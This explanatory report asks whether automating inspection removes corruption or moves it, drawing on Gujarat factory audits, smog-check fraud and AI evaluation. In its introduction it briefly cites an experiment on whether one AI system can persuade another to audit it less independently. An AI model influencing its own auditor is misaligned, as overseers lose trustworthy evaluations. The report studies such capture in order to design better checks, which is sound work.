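# Does automating oversight remove capture or move it? Evidence from tax, emissions testing, content moderation and AI evaluation

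## What capture is and where an inspection can be corrupted

Governments and companies inspect what they cannot take on trust, such as factory smoke, car exhaust or a shop's accounts. For most of history a person did the inspecting, and people who stood to lose from an honest inspection bribed, pressured or misled the inspector. Automation hands some or all of the work to a sensor, a software rule or a machine-learning model. A driver cannot bribe a speed camera, but people choose where it points, maintain it and can set its software to ignore certain number plates, and a driver with enough at stake may find it worthwhile to bribe one of them. Whether automated checking lowers the total amount of corruption or only shifts it to other people is therefore an empirical question.

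The same question now arises in AI auditing, where developers and outside evaluators test models for dangerous abilities and bad behaviour. According to Transformer's *Can we ever trust AI to watch over itself?*, AI systems are taking over more of the work of improving models, including running their evaluations. Human overseers know less about the technology than the firms they oversee, and Emmanuel Martin, in GIS Reports' *The intricacies of regulatory capture* (2026), expects the growing complexity of AI to widen that gap and make capture easier. Replacing the human auditor with a model might help, but the model may also be open to influence. *Who Audits the Auditors?*, an experiment on the blog Strange Loop Canon, tested whether one AI system can make another audit it less independently just by explaining its point of view. Older fields of inspection have a much longer record of what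 happens when machines replace inspectors.

### Capture, gaming and honest error

Capture means that an overseer, or whoever controls the overseer, comes to serve the inspected party (the firm, person, local government or AI developer being checked) instead of the public. The Chicago economist George Stigler made the idea famous in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), where he argued that an industry as a rule acquires its regulation, which then works mainly for the industry's benefit. One of his examples was the limits that American states put on truck weights in the early 1930s, when trucks were beginning to take freight from the railroads. Texas and Louisiana allowed a truck that served a single railroad station to carry 14,000 pounds, but limited trucks that served two or more stations, and so competed with the railroads, to 7,000 pounds. Across the 48 states, Stigler found looser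 limits where farmers owned more trucks, where roads were better, and where railroads carried freight over distances too long for trucks to be much of a threat.

Carrigan and Coglianese, in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*, point out that Stigler never used the phrase "regulatory capture" in his article, and political scientists had described captured agencies well before it. Carrigan and Coglianese also relay an alternative reading of the truck figures. Sparsely populated states have long rail hauls, and heavy trucks endanger fewer people there, so a legislature that cared only for the public might have written the same limits.

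That weakness is common in the literature, and Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, set a stricter standard. They define regulation as captured when the industry's own intent and action consistently or repeatedly direct it away from the public interest and toward the industry's. Anyone who alleges capture should offer an account of the public interest that evidence could refute, show that policy moved away from it toward the industry's interest, and show that the industry deliberately pushed hard enough to explain an appreciable part of the move. Showing that a firm benefits from a lax rule is not enough, because drift or a mistake could have produced the same rule. Carpenter and Moss also distinguish weak capture, where the public still gains from having the regulation, from strong capture, where it would do better with no regulation or with a wholly new agency.

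Other scholars doubt that capture requires a deliberate plan. In an interview with ProMarket, the legal scholar James Kwak described "cultural capture" as more an outcome than a strategy. In his account, regulators come to take the industry's side through prestige or information, with no payment. *Regulatory Capture* (Dal Bó, 2006) reviews models that include informational lobbying, coercive pressure and the "revolving door" through which officials move into industry jobs. Requiring proof of intent is sensible before accusing an agency, but it is too narrow a test for judging the design of an inspection, because an overseer who has absorbed the inspected party's view passes the same violations as one who took money. This report therefore counts influence by the inspected party as capture, even without proof of intent.

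Gaming means producing a good result on a check without the conduct the check is meant to show, and it requires no influence over the overseer. Volkswagen did this with cars that recognised the laboratory test. Bevan and Hood (2006), in *What's Measured Is What Matters*, collected examples from English hospitals and ambulance services in the early 2000s, when the government published ratings based on targets and managers feared for their jobs. Emergency patients had to reach a hospital bed within 12 hours, so some hospitals put trolleys in hallways and counted them as beds. Ambulances had to reach three quarters of life-threatening calls within eight minutes. Inspectors found that a third of ambulance services had "corrected" their response times, and some records showed a spike at eight minutes instead of the smooth decline expected from accurate reporting. Bevan and Hood distinguish "honest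 triers", who do not fiddle their figures even when the figures are bad, from "reactive gamers", who share the goals of the system but will game it given a reason and an opportunity. They feared that targets turn honest triers into reactive gamers, because honest managers learn that honesty puts them at a disadvantage.

An honest error is a wrong result that nobody sought. A badly calibrated instrument and a tired clerk both produce false passes, meaning violations recorded as compliance. Bevan and Hood cite spot checks by the Audit Commission, a public audit body, which found reporting errors at 19 of 41 hospital trusts in 2002 and evidence of deliberate misreporting of waiting lists at three. Treating every trust with errors as dishonest would have overstated the dishonesty about sixfold. It is just as easy to mistake corruption for error, since a corrupt inspector will usually claim to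 have made a mistake.

### The stages of an inspection

An inspection is a series of decisions, each made by a different person who could sell it. A city's inspection of restaurant kitchens, for example, has six stages.

1. Setting the rule. The council decides how warm a refrigerator may get, and the restaurant trade persuades it to adopt a limit that almost any refrigerator meets.
2. Choosing whom to check. An official draws up the week's visits and leaves a friend's restaurant off the list.
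3. Collecting evidence. The inspector writes down a temperature without opening the refrigerator.
4. Judging. The inspector takes an accurate reading, well over the limit, and records the breach as trivial.
5. Granting exceptions. A manager excuses one restaurant from the rule during renovations, and the renovations never end.
6. Imposing consequences. The inspector reports a failure, and the office never sends the fine.

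Who pays and runs the overseer matters for all six. If each restaurant hires its own inspector and may hire a different one next year, every inspector has a reason to be lenient, even without a bribe. Factories in the Indian state of Gujarat chose and paid their own pollution auditors.

Discretion, the freedom to decide whom to check, how to check and what to conclude, is present to some degree at every stage. Removing it from one stage leaves it in the others. A perfect thermometer that reports to the city every minute would end the invented temperatures at the third stage, but the friend's restaurant could still get its waiver at the fifth. Gaming happens mostly where the overseer collects evidence, as when the cook moves the spoiled meat to a van on the morning of the visit.

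### When a bribe pays

The standard economic account of a corrupt inspector is the economist Jean Tirole's 1986 model of collusion in organisations. In the model, a principal (the public, or a ministry acting for it) cannot directly observe how an agent (the inspected party) behaves, so it employs a supervisor to look. The supervisor sometimes finds hard evidence about the agent and can either report it or conceal it. Because the agent gains from concealment, it may offer the supervisor a share of the gain.

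Write G for what the inspected party gains from a false pass, p for the probability that someone catches the inspector, and L for what the inspector then loses. If both care only about money and can trust each other to keep the deal, a bribe is possible when

G > p × L

The left-hand side is the most the inspected party will pay, and the right-hand side is the least the inspector will accept. Suppose a pass is worth 1,000 to a restaurant owner, and the inspector faces a 5 per cent chance of losing 10,000. The expected penalty is 500, so any bribe between 500 and 1,000 leaves both better off. The city can prevent such bribes by catching more inspectors or punishing them more severely. At a 5 per cent risk, the loss would have to reach 20,000. Tirole's remedy is for the principal to reward the supervisor for reporting evidence, by at least as much as the agent would pay to suppress it. In his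 model, the supervisor can hide evidence but cannot forge it. Where inspectors can invent violations, the same reward encourages extortion.

Suppose the city now replaces its inspectors with an automated system under one operator, meaning whoever installs, maintains, configures or supplies the check. The operator controls 1,000 tests. The penalty is far heavier than before, at 200,000, and the chance of detection is still 5 per cent, so the operator's expected loss is 10,000. Corrupting the operator is worth 1,000 × 1,000, or 1,000,000. Bribing 1,000 separate inspectors would have cost at least 500,000, or 500 per false pass, whereas the operator breaks even at 10 per false pass.

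These numbers are invented, and the calculation rests on two assumptions. The first is that one buyer wants all 1,000 passes, or that many buyers can pay without word getting out. A car maker with a whole fleet to certify could be the single buyer, but a thousand rival restaurants would be unlikely to keep the secret. The second is that the risk of detection stays at 5 per cent, although fraud on a large scale leaves more evidence. If an outside team repeated a random 5 per cent of the tests (a back-check), it would examine 50 cases. An operator who had sold all 1,000 passes could not explain 50 wrong results as bad luck, so detection would be close to certain. Even then, the operator would lose only 200,000, a fifth of the prize, so the city needs both the back-check and a penalty in proportion to the number of cases the operator controls.

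Tirole's model assumes the principal is honest. It therefore covers an inspector who sells a verdict, but not Stigler's example of truck weight limits, where the interested party had influenced the people who wrote the rule.

### From officials to system designers

Bovens and Zouridis (2002), in *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies*, describe where discretion goes when an agency computerises, using Dutch student grants as an example. By their account, the officials who handled grants once had great freedom. They estimated the income of shopkeepers who kept poor accounts, and gave a girl less money than a boy because she could sew her own clothes. One head of department saw a student arrive by car and concluded that anyone with a car could pay for an education. Computers arrived in the mid-1960s, at first to store records and print decisions. But automating one step meant standardising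 the steps before it, and by the early 1980s officials did little more than press a button to accept what the computer proposed. After a new law in 1986, the computer decided alone, and a person looked at a case only if the student objected.

Their second case, speeding fines, changed more abruptly, with a new law and a new information system in 1990. Laid out by the stages above, it looks like this:

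| Stage | Before 1990 | After the change |
|---|---|---|
| Setting the rule | Legislators write the law | Legislators write the law, and designers turn it into software |
| Choosing whom to check | A patrol notices a speeding car | The police decide where cameras stand |
| Collecting evidence | An officer observes and stops the driver | A camera photographs the number plate |
| Judging | Officer, prosecutor and judge weigh the circumstances | Each speed carries a fixed fine |
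| Granting exceptions | The officer gives a warning, or the prosecutor lowers or waives the penalty | A prosecutor sees only the few cases that drivers appeal |
| Imposing consequences | The police collect, and persistent non-payers often escape | A central agency's computers send the fine and pursue payment |

Drivers can no longer charm or bribe a traffic officer, because they don't meet one when fines are automated. Bovens and Zouridis regard this as a near-perfect application of the law, but they also see a drawback. A prosecutor could once reduce the fine of a driver who proved that a traffic sign was missing, and the new law forbids this. The remaining discretion belongs to system designers, legal staff and IT experts, who choose the definitions, settle what vague terms mean and decide which databases to connect. Each choice applies to every case. In the student-grant system, for example,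 the designers translated the rules on travel expenses in a way that an administrative court later rejected. Bovens and Zouridis ask to whom these people are accountable, since appeals and supervisors' signatures developed to check officials who decide one case at a time.

Their evidence comes from only two Dutch agencies, and they confine the argument to large "decision-making factories" that apply detailed legal rules to thousands of similar cases. Neither case involves a bribe, so the cases show only that discretion moved. Corruption moves with it only if someone outside has enough to gain from a designer's choice and a way to influence the designer. That may be true of an industry with a thousand tests at stake, but it isn't true of a single student.

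### Sensors, fixed rules and learned models

"Automated verification" covers three kinds of tools, which many systems combine. A sensor measures something physical, such as speed or the concentration of a gas, and a person can tamper with it by moving it or changing the air around it. A fixed software rule applies written conditions, such as a table of fines, and anyone who can edit the conditions or the input data can corrupt its results. A machine-learning model learns its criteria from examples, so its verdicts also depend on who chose and labelled the examples.

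The difference matters most when someone tries to find out whether a check has been skewed. An auditor with access to a fixed rule can read it, and a second instrument can expose a faulty sensor. Reading the code of a learned model reveals much less. Colin McCubbins notes in *Computational Environments as Administrative Procedures as Instruments of Political Control* that training on the same data can produce many different models with about the same error rate, and that slight changes to a model's input can alter its verdict. Often the developers cannot explain a particular result. An operator who chose one of those models because it favored a client would leave little trace in the code.

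McCubbins points out that rewards and punishments discipline officials but have no effect on an algorithm, so control has to extend to the data, the software and the deployment procedures around it. This matters for the bribe inequality because, in Tirole's terms, only the machine's operator can lose L or benefit from a share of G. A penalty therefore deters only if it reaches the operator. Most of the evidence on automation and corruption concerns sensors and fixed rules, so anything it implies about learned models, including AI models that grade other AI systems, rests partly on analogy.

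### The test: removed or moved

Reported figures cannot show whether automation worked, because a corrupted check still produces passing results. The test in every case below is therefore an independent measurement of the same conduct, one that neither the inspected party nor the first overseer controls. Satellite data can provide this for air pollution, and roadside measurements of passing cars can provide it for vehicle tests. Automation removed corruption if the independent measurement improves afterward, but only moved it if the reported figures improve and the independent measurement does not.

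The English hospitals show how such a comparison works, although the change there was a system of targets, not automation. Hospitals had to deal with emergency patients within four hours. In the official record, the share of patients who spent no more than four hours in the department rose from 77 per cent in 2002 to 96 per cent in 2004/05. In patient surveys, the share reporting a stay of under four hours rose from 69 per cent in 2002/03 to 77 per cent in 2004/05. The periods do not match exactly and patients misremember, but an official gain of 19 percentage points against 8 in the surveys suggests that waits did shorten and that a good part of the reported improvement was not real.

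Comparison with places that kept the old system helps establish whether targets caused a change. In March 2003, according to official records, almost no patient in England had waited more than a year for planned hospital admission, compared with 10 per cent in Scotland, 16 per cent in Wales and 22 per cent in Northern Ireland, none of which had such a regime. This is good evidence that the targets had some effect, but since all four figures came from official records, it doesn't establish whether patients waited less or their waits were counted differently.

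An independent measurement can also be too narrow. One major English hospital met its target for new eye patients by cancelling and delaying follow-up appointments, which no target covered, and at least 25 patients lost their vision over two years. An independent survey of new patients' waiting times would have confirmed that the hospital met its target and missed the harm to existing patients. When the official and independent measurements do disagree, the gap alone doesn't show who caused it. An operator who sold passes, a firm that gamed a working sensor and a technician who calibrated the sensor badly can all produce the same discrepancy. To tell these cases apart, investigators have to go back through the stages of the inspection and find out who could have changed the result and who gained from it.

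## Factory audits in Gujarat: auditors paid by the factories

In 1995 farmers in Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, sued the state government for letting factories dump effluent into an irrigation canal. According to *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* (2019), from the development-evaluation funder 3ie, the state's High Court responded by ordering the worst polluters to undergo yearly audits by outside specialists. The state regulator, the Gujarat Pollution Control Board, had too few staff to monitor some 20,000 plants, so the private auditors were to inspect factories on its behalf, though each factory hired and paid its own auditor.

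The court did foresee problems, so the scheme limited each audit team to 15 plants a year, required audit firms to give up a client after three years, and let the Board strike off anyone who filed a false report. The prices show that these rules achieved little. A proper audit required three visits a year and laboratory tests, and cost about 40,000 rupees ($800 at the time) at a typical textile plant. Factories reported paying 24,000 on average, and both they and the auditors told researchers that a report could be bought for 10,000 to 15,000. At that price, many auditors cannot have taken all the measurements they reported.

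Factories hired and paid their own auditors, so the fee worked like a bribe, and a reputation for leniency brought auditors more clients. AI developers that choose their own outside evaluators have similar influence over them. The Board thought the reports worthless and read them as a formality, so a dishonest auditor had little to fear. Factory owners asked the court to scrap the audits because, they argued, the Board never followed them up.

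### The experiment

In 2009 and 2010, Duflo, Greenstone and two other economists worked with the Board to test a different arrangement at 473 plants around Gujarat's two largest cities, Ahmedabad and Surat. They randomly assigned 233 plants to the new system and left 240 under the old one as a control group (*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013).

In the new system, the researchers chose each plant's auditor at random, and the plant had to accept the choice. They paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a small profit, from a central pool raised for the study. Engineering colleges then back-checked a random 20 per cent of the auditors' readings. Their staff arrived unannounced, usually within a couple of weeks of the audit, and measured the same pollutants at the same points. Auditors knew how likely a back-check was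 but not which readings would be checked.

In the second year, the researchers also tied pay to accuracy, measured by how closely an auditor's readings matched the back-checks. The least accurate quarter of auditors earned 35,000 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the more accurate half 52,500, so average pay stayed the same. An auditor who regularly falsified readings could lose 17,500 rupees on every audit, more than a ready-made report had cost on the old market.

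Late in the second year, the colleges also back-checked a sample of control plants, without warning the auditors or passing the results to the Board. The researchers therefore had independent measurements under both systems.

### Readings just below the limit

The clearest sign of fraud was in the figures for suspended particles, the soot and dust from boiler chimneys. The legal limit was 150 milligrams per cubic metre. Auditors in the control group reported that 93 per cent of plants were within the limit. They reported 73 per cent in the narrow range between three quarters of the limit and the limit itself, where a plant would appear compliant without standing out.

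The back-checks found only 19 per cent of plants in the narrow band just below the limit and 59 per cent over it, so true emissions did not cluster as the auditors' readings did. Clustering in the audit reports would not by itself prove that anyone lied. A factory that wants to spend as little as possible on filters will aim to finish just under the limit. A regulator under industry influence might also have set the limit at a level that most plants narrowly meet, which would be capture in the rule-setting, not the audit. In either case, true emissions would cluster below the limit too. The back-checks also found more very clean plants than the auditors had, probably because writing down a safe figure costs less than measuring and documenting a low one.

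Advance notice of audits could explain at most a small part of the gap. Because auditors arranged their visits ahead of time, a factory could run its filters properly for the day, and an honest auditor would then record a misleadingly low figure. But auditors booked their visits in the same way in both groups, and most of the gap disappeared under the new system.

### False passes and real pollution

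Across all the air and water pollutants, the back-checks found 55.7 per cent of readings at control plants within the legal limit. Auditors reported a share 28.8 percentage points higher. At plants under the new system, that gap was 23.4 percentage points smaller, a fall of about four fifths.

| Readings that auditors passed in excess of the back-checks | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| All pollutants | 28.8 points | 5.4 points |
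| Water pollutants | 27.3 points | 10.7 points |
| Air pollutants | 31.1 points | −3.4 points |

The negative figure for air is too close to zero to be meaningful. These are net figures, since a compliant reading that an auditor wrongly failed would cancel out a false pass. The researchers picked many of the control plants for these back-checks because their auditors also worked under the new system, so 28.8 points only approximates the rate for all control plants. False reporting continued under the new system, whose auditors still put 39 per cent of particle readings in the suspicious band just under the limit, against 14 per cent in the back-checks.

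About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured emissions at plants in both groups, including those that had never filed a report, to see whether more honest reporting had reduced pollution. Average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower under the new system. *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, from J-PAL, a research network to which the four economists belong, puts the reduction at 28 per cent. Nearly all of it was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was statistically indistinguishable from zero.

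This result is less certain than the one on false passes. A few extremely dirty control plants account for part of the effect, which shrank to 0.11 standard deviations when the researchers capped the top 1 per cent of readings. They argue that the extreme readings are genuine, because those plants had records of violations and their other samples were also far above average.

The share of readings within the limit rose by only 2.7 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. The dirtiest plants had cut their emissions but still exceeded the limit. Duflo and colleagues explain this by the Board's penalties. The Board threatened closure or cut off the plant's utilities in under 10 per cent of cases when its own inspectors found a reading less than one and a half times the limit, and in over 70 per cent when the reading was more than ten times the limit. An accurate report was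 therefore likely to bring such penalties only for the worst polluters, so they were the ones that cut their emissions.

### Which part of the reform did the work

The experiment could not show which parts of the package had an effect, because every plant under the new system got all of them. The researchers had 473 plants, too few to test each part separately, but they have some indirect evidence.

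Nine audit firms in the first year and 15 in the second worked in both groups at once. The same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as compliant at a plant under the new system than at a control plant. The improvement therefore did not come from recruiting more honest or more competent firms. Higher income alone doesn't explain it either, since a firm could have spent the extra money on better work for all its clients.

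Paying auditors for accuracy seems to have had a separate effect. Auditors under the new system reported higher pollution from the first season, a year before the bonuses existed, so the other parts of the system had an effect without them. Reported pollution then drifted down as the plants became cleaner, but jumped by about a quarter of a standard deviation when the bonuses began. Reported pollution in the control group stayed flat. However, this before-and-after comparison holds only if nothing else changed for the treated plants at that time. The evidence on back-checks is weaker still. Auditors whose control plants had recently been back-checked reported more accurately at control plants afterwards.

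Duflo and colleagues also argue that the parts depend on one another. If a lottery assigns the auditor but nobody repeats the measurements, the factory can pay the auditor on the side. Auditors can still win business by being known as lenient if someone repeats the measurements but factories choose their auditors. In the bribe inequality, random assignment and central payment remove the factory's legal way to reward a false pass, and back-checks raise p, the probability of catching an auditor who accepts an illegal reward.

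Gujarat adopted only some of these parts. The Board's leadership approved random assignment, fixed fees and back-checks in 2012, but the court had to agree, and the change took effect in 2015. According to J-PAL, software now assigns auditors at random, so neither the auditors nor the Board's officials can steer a friendly auditor to a factory. But 3ie found that in 2019 officials were still reviewing the reports themselves, and no one was repeating the measurements at the factories. No official gave a reason, and 3ie suggests a shortage of staff or money, or the influence of existing auditors. If the argument about side payments is right, the state left out the back-checks that protect the other parts. Neither 3ie nor J-PAL gives a false-pass rate for the statewide version, so the fall of four fifths applies only to the experiment.

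India has since made national rules for environmental audits. Vision IAS's *Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change notifies Environment Audit Rules, 2025* (2025) lists random assignment of registered auditors among the rules' features. Policy Circle's *Environment Audit Rules 2025* treats random assignment as only a possibility, and argues that independence will also require rotation, pooled payment and serious penalties for misreporting.

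### When the regulator chooses whom to inspect

The Board also sent its own inspectors, who had wide discretion over which factories to visit. Removing that discretion would be an obvious remedy for favouritism. The same economists tested this in a parallel experiment, reported in *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2018).

Researchers randomly picked half of 960 plants for extra inspections. According to J-PAL's summary of the design, *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*, each of these plants was guaranteed one visit in the first quarter of the year and had a two-in-three chance of another in each later quarter. The Board could not redirect these visits to plants it suspected. Recently retired Board staff carried them out (3ie, 2019). The rate of inspection roughly doubled, but compliance rose only slightly.

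The economists concluded that the extra inspections had gone to the wrong places. Random inspections turned up fewer extreme violators than the ones the Board chose for itself. Officials do not seem to have ignored the extra reports. Those who decided on penalties did not know which inspections belonged to the experiment, and the *Supplement to "The Value of Regulatory Discretion"* (2018) reports no sign that the Board treated the two groups differently once an inspector had filed a report.

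When the Board used its own judgement about where to send inspectors, it concentrated on the plants it thought dirtiest. Half of all plants received less than one inspection a year, while the most suspect might receive ten. The economists modelled this behaviour, and in their simulations, inspections assigned by the Board reduced pollution three times as much as the same number assigned at random.

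The factor of three depends on the model, which assumes that the Board sends its inspectors where they will reduce pollution most. A captured regulator would use its discretion over inspections to spare the plants it favors. The Board's record of finding extreme violators suggests that it did not shield the dirtiest plants as a group, but it could have protected a few without changing the averages much.

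Random assignment worked in the audits because it took the choice of auditor away from the factory, which wanted a lenient one. Every eligible plant needed an audit anyway, so the lottery didn't discard any information about which plants were polluting. Random inspections were disappointing because the regulator, which had some idea where the worst pollution was, no longer chose which plants to visit. An agency can use that knowledge by letting inspectors choose most of the plants they visit and selecting a smaller share at random, which would show whether inspectors are avoiding any plants.

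The Board's knowledge was still poor, and the economists estimate that better monitoring would cut emissions. A later trial fitted sensors to factory chimneys around Surat to monitor emissions continuously. IGC's *Building environmental regulation that enables growth* reports no effect on emissions in the short run, when the Board was not yet using the readings routinely. IGC, a research centre that helped fund the audit experiment, also warns of a familiar conflict of interest, since private laboratories calibrated the devices.

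The audit reform needed no new measuring technology. Auditors and back-check teams used the same equipment and procedures, and people took every reading and wrote every report. Capture fell because the factory no longer chose or paid the auditor and someone else might repeat the measurement. Duflo and colleagues put the cost at about $1,300 per plant, against benefits that they very tentatively estimate at $7,300. An automated check therefore meets only a low standard if it beats auditors paid by the factories. It is harder to beat human auditors working under the reformed terms, who still passed about five more readings in every hundred than they should have.

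## Vehicle smog checks: from tailpipe tests to reading the car's computer

Many governments leave vehicle emissions tests, or smog checks, to private garages. Motorists usually choose and pay the garage, as Gujarat's factories chose and paid their auditors. They have a similar interest in a lenient one, because a failed test can mean a large repair bill, while other people breathe most of the exhaust. For decades garages measured that exhaust at the tailpipe. Many American states now test newer cars by plugging into the on-board computer instead, which leaves the inspector little to measure.

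### Donor cars in Mexico City

Mexico City has required smog checks twice a year since 1990. In 2003 its Federal District had 80 licensed centres, nearly all private. On paper, the city controlled them tightly. Centres had to buy approved equipment and software, officials inspected them unannounced, and cameras filmed the tests. A computer read the emissions directly from the tailpipe, so technicians could not type in a result, but they did type in the car's details. A technician who took a bribe could test a clean "donor" car and file its readings under the dirty car's registration. In 2002 undercover reporters took a car with excessive emissions to seven centres, and six passed it for a tip of 5 to 40 dollars.

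Oliva (2012), in *Environmental Regulations and Corruption*, looked for donor cars in the 2003 records of 1.6 million vehicles. If one donor supplies the readings for several cars in a row, those readings will be more alike than readings from unrelated cars. Oliva predicted each car's emissions from its age, engine and other characteristics, then tested whether the previous car's readings improved the prediction, which they should not do at an honest centre. The results pointed to cheating at 63 of the 80 centres.

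This test identifies centres that cheat but not the owners who paid. To estimate how many owners paid, Oliva used the centres with little sign of cheating to work out how likely each kind of car was to pass a fair test. Across the whole fleet, more cars passed than these odds predicted. Oliva then modelled owners as choosing between a fair test, a bribe and missing the deadline, and found the bribery rate that best fitted the actual sequences of tests and retests. At least 9.6 per cent of owners of old cars had paid a bribe of about $20. The figure is a minimum because owners who plan to cheat may avoid the honest centres. The cars tested there would then be cleaner than average, and the estimated odds of passing a fair test would be too high.

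The official test cost about $16, and a false pass added little more than that to the bill. The bribe inequality implies that technicians who sold passes that cheaply thought they ran very little risk.

Some dirty cars pass without a bribe because emissions vary from one test to the next. Oliva cites figures from Phoenix, where 8 per cent of cars that passed at the first attempt would fail an immediate retest, as would 32 per cent of those that failed once and then passed. In Mexico City every second retest was free, so owners could keep trying at little cost.

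### Tighter limits in New York

On 1 April 2003 New York State lowered its emissions limits for hydrocarbons and nitrogen oxides, mainly for cars from the 1980s and early 1990s. Cars that had only just passed before should then have failed until their owners repaired them. Pierce and Snyder (2012), in *Discretion and Manipulation by Experts*, studied each car's first test that year. Over half of the cars that the new limits put at risk of failing still passed.

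Honest repairs cannot easily explain this, because the results shifted within a day of the change, and even within hours. Owners also had little reason to repair a car before its first test, because the retest after a repair was free. The number of results dropped sharply just above the limit, much as the false particle readings in Gujarat clustered just below the limit there.

The inspectors' discretion came from a rule meant to prevent unfair failures. To allow for mistakes and faulty machines, they could abort the first test twice without reporting it to the state. This let an inspector see how close a car was to the limit before any result counted, and then make a temporary adjustment or substitute a cleaner car. Pierce and Snyder inferred manipulation from the overall pattern of results, but could not show that any particular test was false.

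### Why competing stations are lenient

Leniency was profitable for stations even without a bribe. Drivers tend to return to a station that has passed them, and an old car that stays on the road will need more repairs. Pierce and Snyder cite an estimate of $2,089 a year for servicing and repairing one five-year-old sport utility vehicle. Failing a car could bring in at most $450 in emissions repairs, because an owner who had spent that much could get a one-year waiver.

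Barahona, Montero and Skorin (2026), in *Competition and Misconduct in Certification Markets*, measured the effect of competition among testing firms in Chile, where the transport ministry decides by public tender how many firms may test cars in each area. About half of the more than 50 local markets they studied have a single firm. The ministry added competitors in 13 markets between 2013 and 2024. Using over 15 million inspections of cars at least ten years old, they compared results for the same cars and the same firms before and after a competitor entered.

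After a rival entered, the existing firm's pass rate rose by nearly 10 percentage points for the whole inspection and by about 5 points for the smog check. Firms had been passing 90 per cent of cars on the smog check, so the share they failed fell by about half. Pass rates began to rise at least two quarters before the rival opened, when firms already knew it was coming and could start building a reputation for easy passes.

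Two stations that share a fixed number of customers would both do better if both stayed strict. When both are lenient, neither gains customers and both risk their licences. But either can take customers from a strict rival by passing more cars. The effect in Chile was largest where a monopoly ended, and additional competitors changed little. This pattern would explain why studies in California and New York, where stations already had many rivals, found that one more nearby made almost no difference.

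State air monitors, which the stations do not control, recorded about 20 per cent more pollution in markets where a competitor entered. That is a surprisingly large increase from passing about one more old car in twenty. The ministry added competitors mainly where vehicle numbers were growing, and more traffic would also raise pollution. Barahona and colleagues reduce this problem by looking at changes around the date of entry, but may not have removed it.

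The economists conclude that the government should choose a single provider for each area by competitive tender. Ireland, Portugal and Spain already have such arrangements. The economists estimate that vehicle emissions in Santiago are 31 per cent higher than they would be with single providers, and would be 55.5 per cent higher with no smog check at all. If a city wants several firms, they suggest assigning each car to a station and making drivers pay a tax, or trade allowances, to switch.

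Like Gujarat's lottery, both proposals stop the inspected party from shopping for a lenient inspector. They do less to prevent ordinary bribery. A technician at a monopoly station can still take $20 from a driver, and anyone who corrupts the firm itself controls every test in the area.

### What the plug-in test removed

American cars from the 1996 model year onward carry a standard diagnostic system. The car's computer checks parts such as the catalytic converter and the oxygen sensors. When a part fails a check, the computer stores a fault code and turns on a dashboard lamp. At the station, an inspector plugs an analyser into a port in the car and downloads the codes, the state of the lamp and a record of which checks the computer has completed. Software then applies fixed rules to determine whether the car passes.

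An inspector who reads the car's computer has no exhaust probe to adjust and no borderline reading to repeat until it comes out lower, and so loses most of the discretion that Pierce and Snyder described. But the state then has to trust the data from the car's computer, and a manufacturer could write software to falsify it, much as Volkswagen wrote software to cheat on laboratory tests.

Inspectors still make some of the decisions. In Texas, they enter the car's weight by hand. About 1,600 cars in 2022 and 2023 failed as light vehicles and then passed as heavy ones, which face looser standards. At one station this happened in 30 per cent of retests. Inspectors also record whether the warning lamp is lit, and in 243,982 inspections they entered a pass when the downloaded data indicated a failure.

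These figures come from *Evaluation of the Texas Vehicle Emissions Inspection and Maintenance Program* (Palacios, Lindner and colleagues, 2024), a study by contractors for the state's environmental agency. It covers the areas around Dallas and Houston, where Texas introduced plug-in tests alongside tailpipe tests in 2002 and dropped the tailpipe tests on 1 January 2020.

### Clean scanning in Texas

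Inspectors also still choose which car to plug in, so they can still use a donor car. The Texas Department of Public Safety (Texas DPS), which licenses the stations, calls a test "clean scanning" when another car or a simulator supplies the data. In both cities, the computer recorded its data accurately, but inspectors fraudulently attached the data to the wrong vehicle.

A shop with a simulator can record an inspection without a car present. In January 2023, reporters watched a small Dallas shop for 75 minutes and saw no cars enter or leave, while state records showed 23 inspections there, according to NBC 5's *Investigators Believe Millions of Texas Cars Were Never Checked*. Investigators told the station that clean scans sold on social media for $100 to $500.

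Palacios and colleagues searched for clean scans in about 20 million plug-in tests from 2022 and 2023. Besides fault codes, a car's computer transmits details that help to identify it, such as its vehicle number and software version. The evaluators combined six of these into an electronic profile. They also built a "readiness profile" from which of four emission-control systems the computer monitors, since this varies by model. Neither profile should change when a car returns for a retest after failing. Different makes of analyser can record the same car differently, so they compared only tests done on the same make of analyser, which left about 779,000 retests.

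| Comparison of first test and retest | Retests | Evaluators' interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| Both profiles match | 677,681 (87.0%) | Very likely honest |
| Only the electronic profile differs | 66,462 (8.5%) | Fraud likely |
| Both profiles differ | 34,221 (4.4%) | Fraud very likely |
| Only the readiness profile differs | 390 (under 0.1%) | Unclear |

The 8.5 per cent figure is the weaker one because retests follow repairs, and a mechanic who reprograms the car's computer during a repair can change its electronic profile. The evaluators thought reprogramming was an unlikely explanation in most cases but could not say how often it applied. It seems unlikely to explain the results at the worst stations, where both profiles differed in more than 95 per cent of retests.

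The comparison's larger gap is that it can't detect a substitution at the first test, because it treats that test as the true profile. An inspector who expects a car to fail can use the donor from the start, so the car passes and is never retested. The 779,000 retests were under 4 per cent of all tests in the two years, so the rate among them is weak evidence about the rest.

Another check covers first tests, though only for older cars. Before about 2010, manufacturers used several protocols for the car's computer to communicate with an analyser. One of the contractors had used records from a tightly controlled inspection programme elsewhere to build a table of which protocol each model should use. The evaluators could look up about two thirds of the cars from model years 1998 to 2009. The protocol was wrong for the car in 26 per cent of passed tests and in 1 per cent of failed ones.

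The difference between the two rates is strong evidence of fraud. Mistakes in the table or faulty connections should affect passes and failures about equally, but people would use a donor car only to get a pass. If the 1 per cent is ordinary error, roughly a quarter of the passes for these older cars were probably false. Almost all cars built after 2010 use the same protocol, so this check will become less useful as older cars leave the road.

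### Whether fraud fell

The 4.4 per cent in Texas and the 9.6 per cent in Mexico City measure different things, so they don't show that the plug-in test cut fraud by half. Oliva estimated the share of old-car owners who paid a bribe, inferred from an excess of passes. The Texas figure is the share of retests in which the data appear to come from another vehicle. Cars that need a retest have already failed, so their owners have more reason to cheat than most. This biases the figure upward as an estimate for all tests, while undetected substitution at the first test biases it downward. The two places also differ in incomes, repair costs and enforcement, and the data are nearly twenty years apart.

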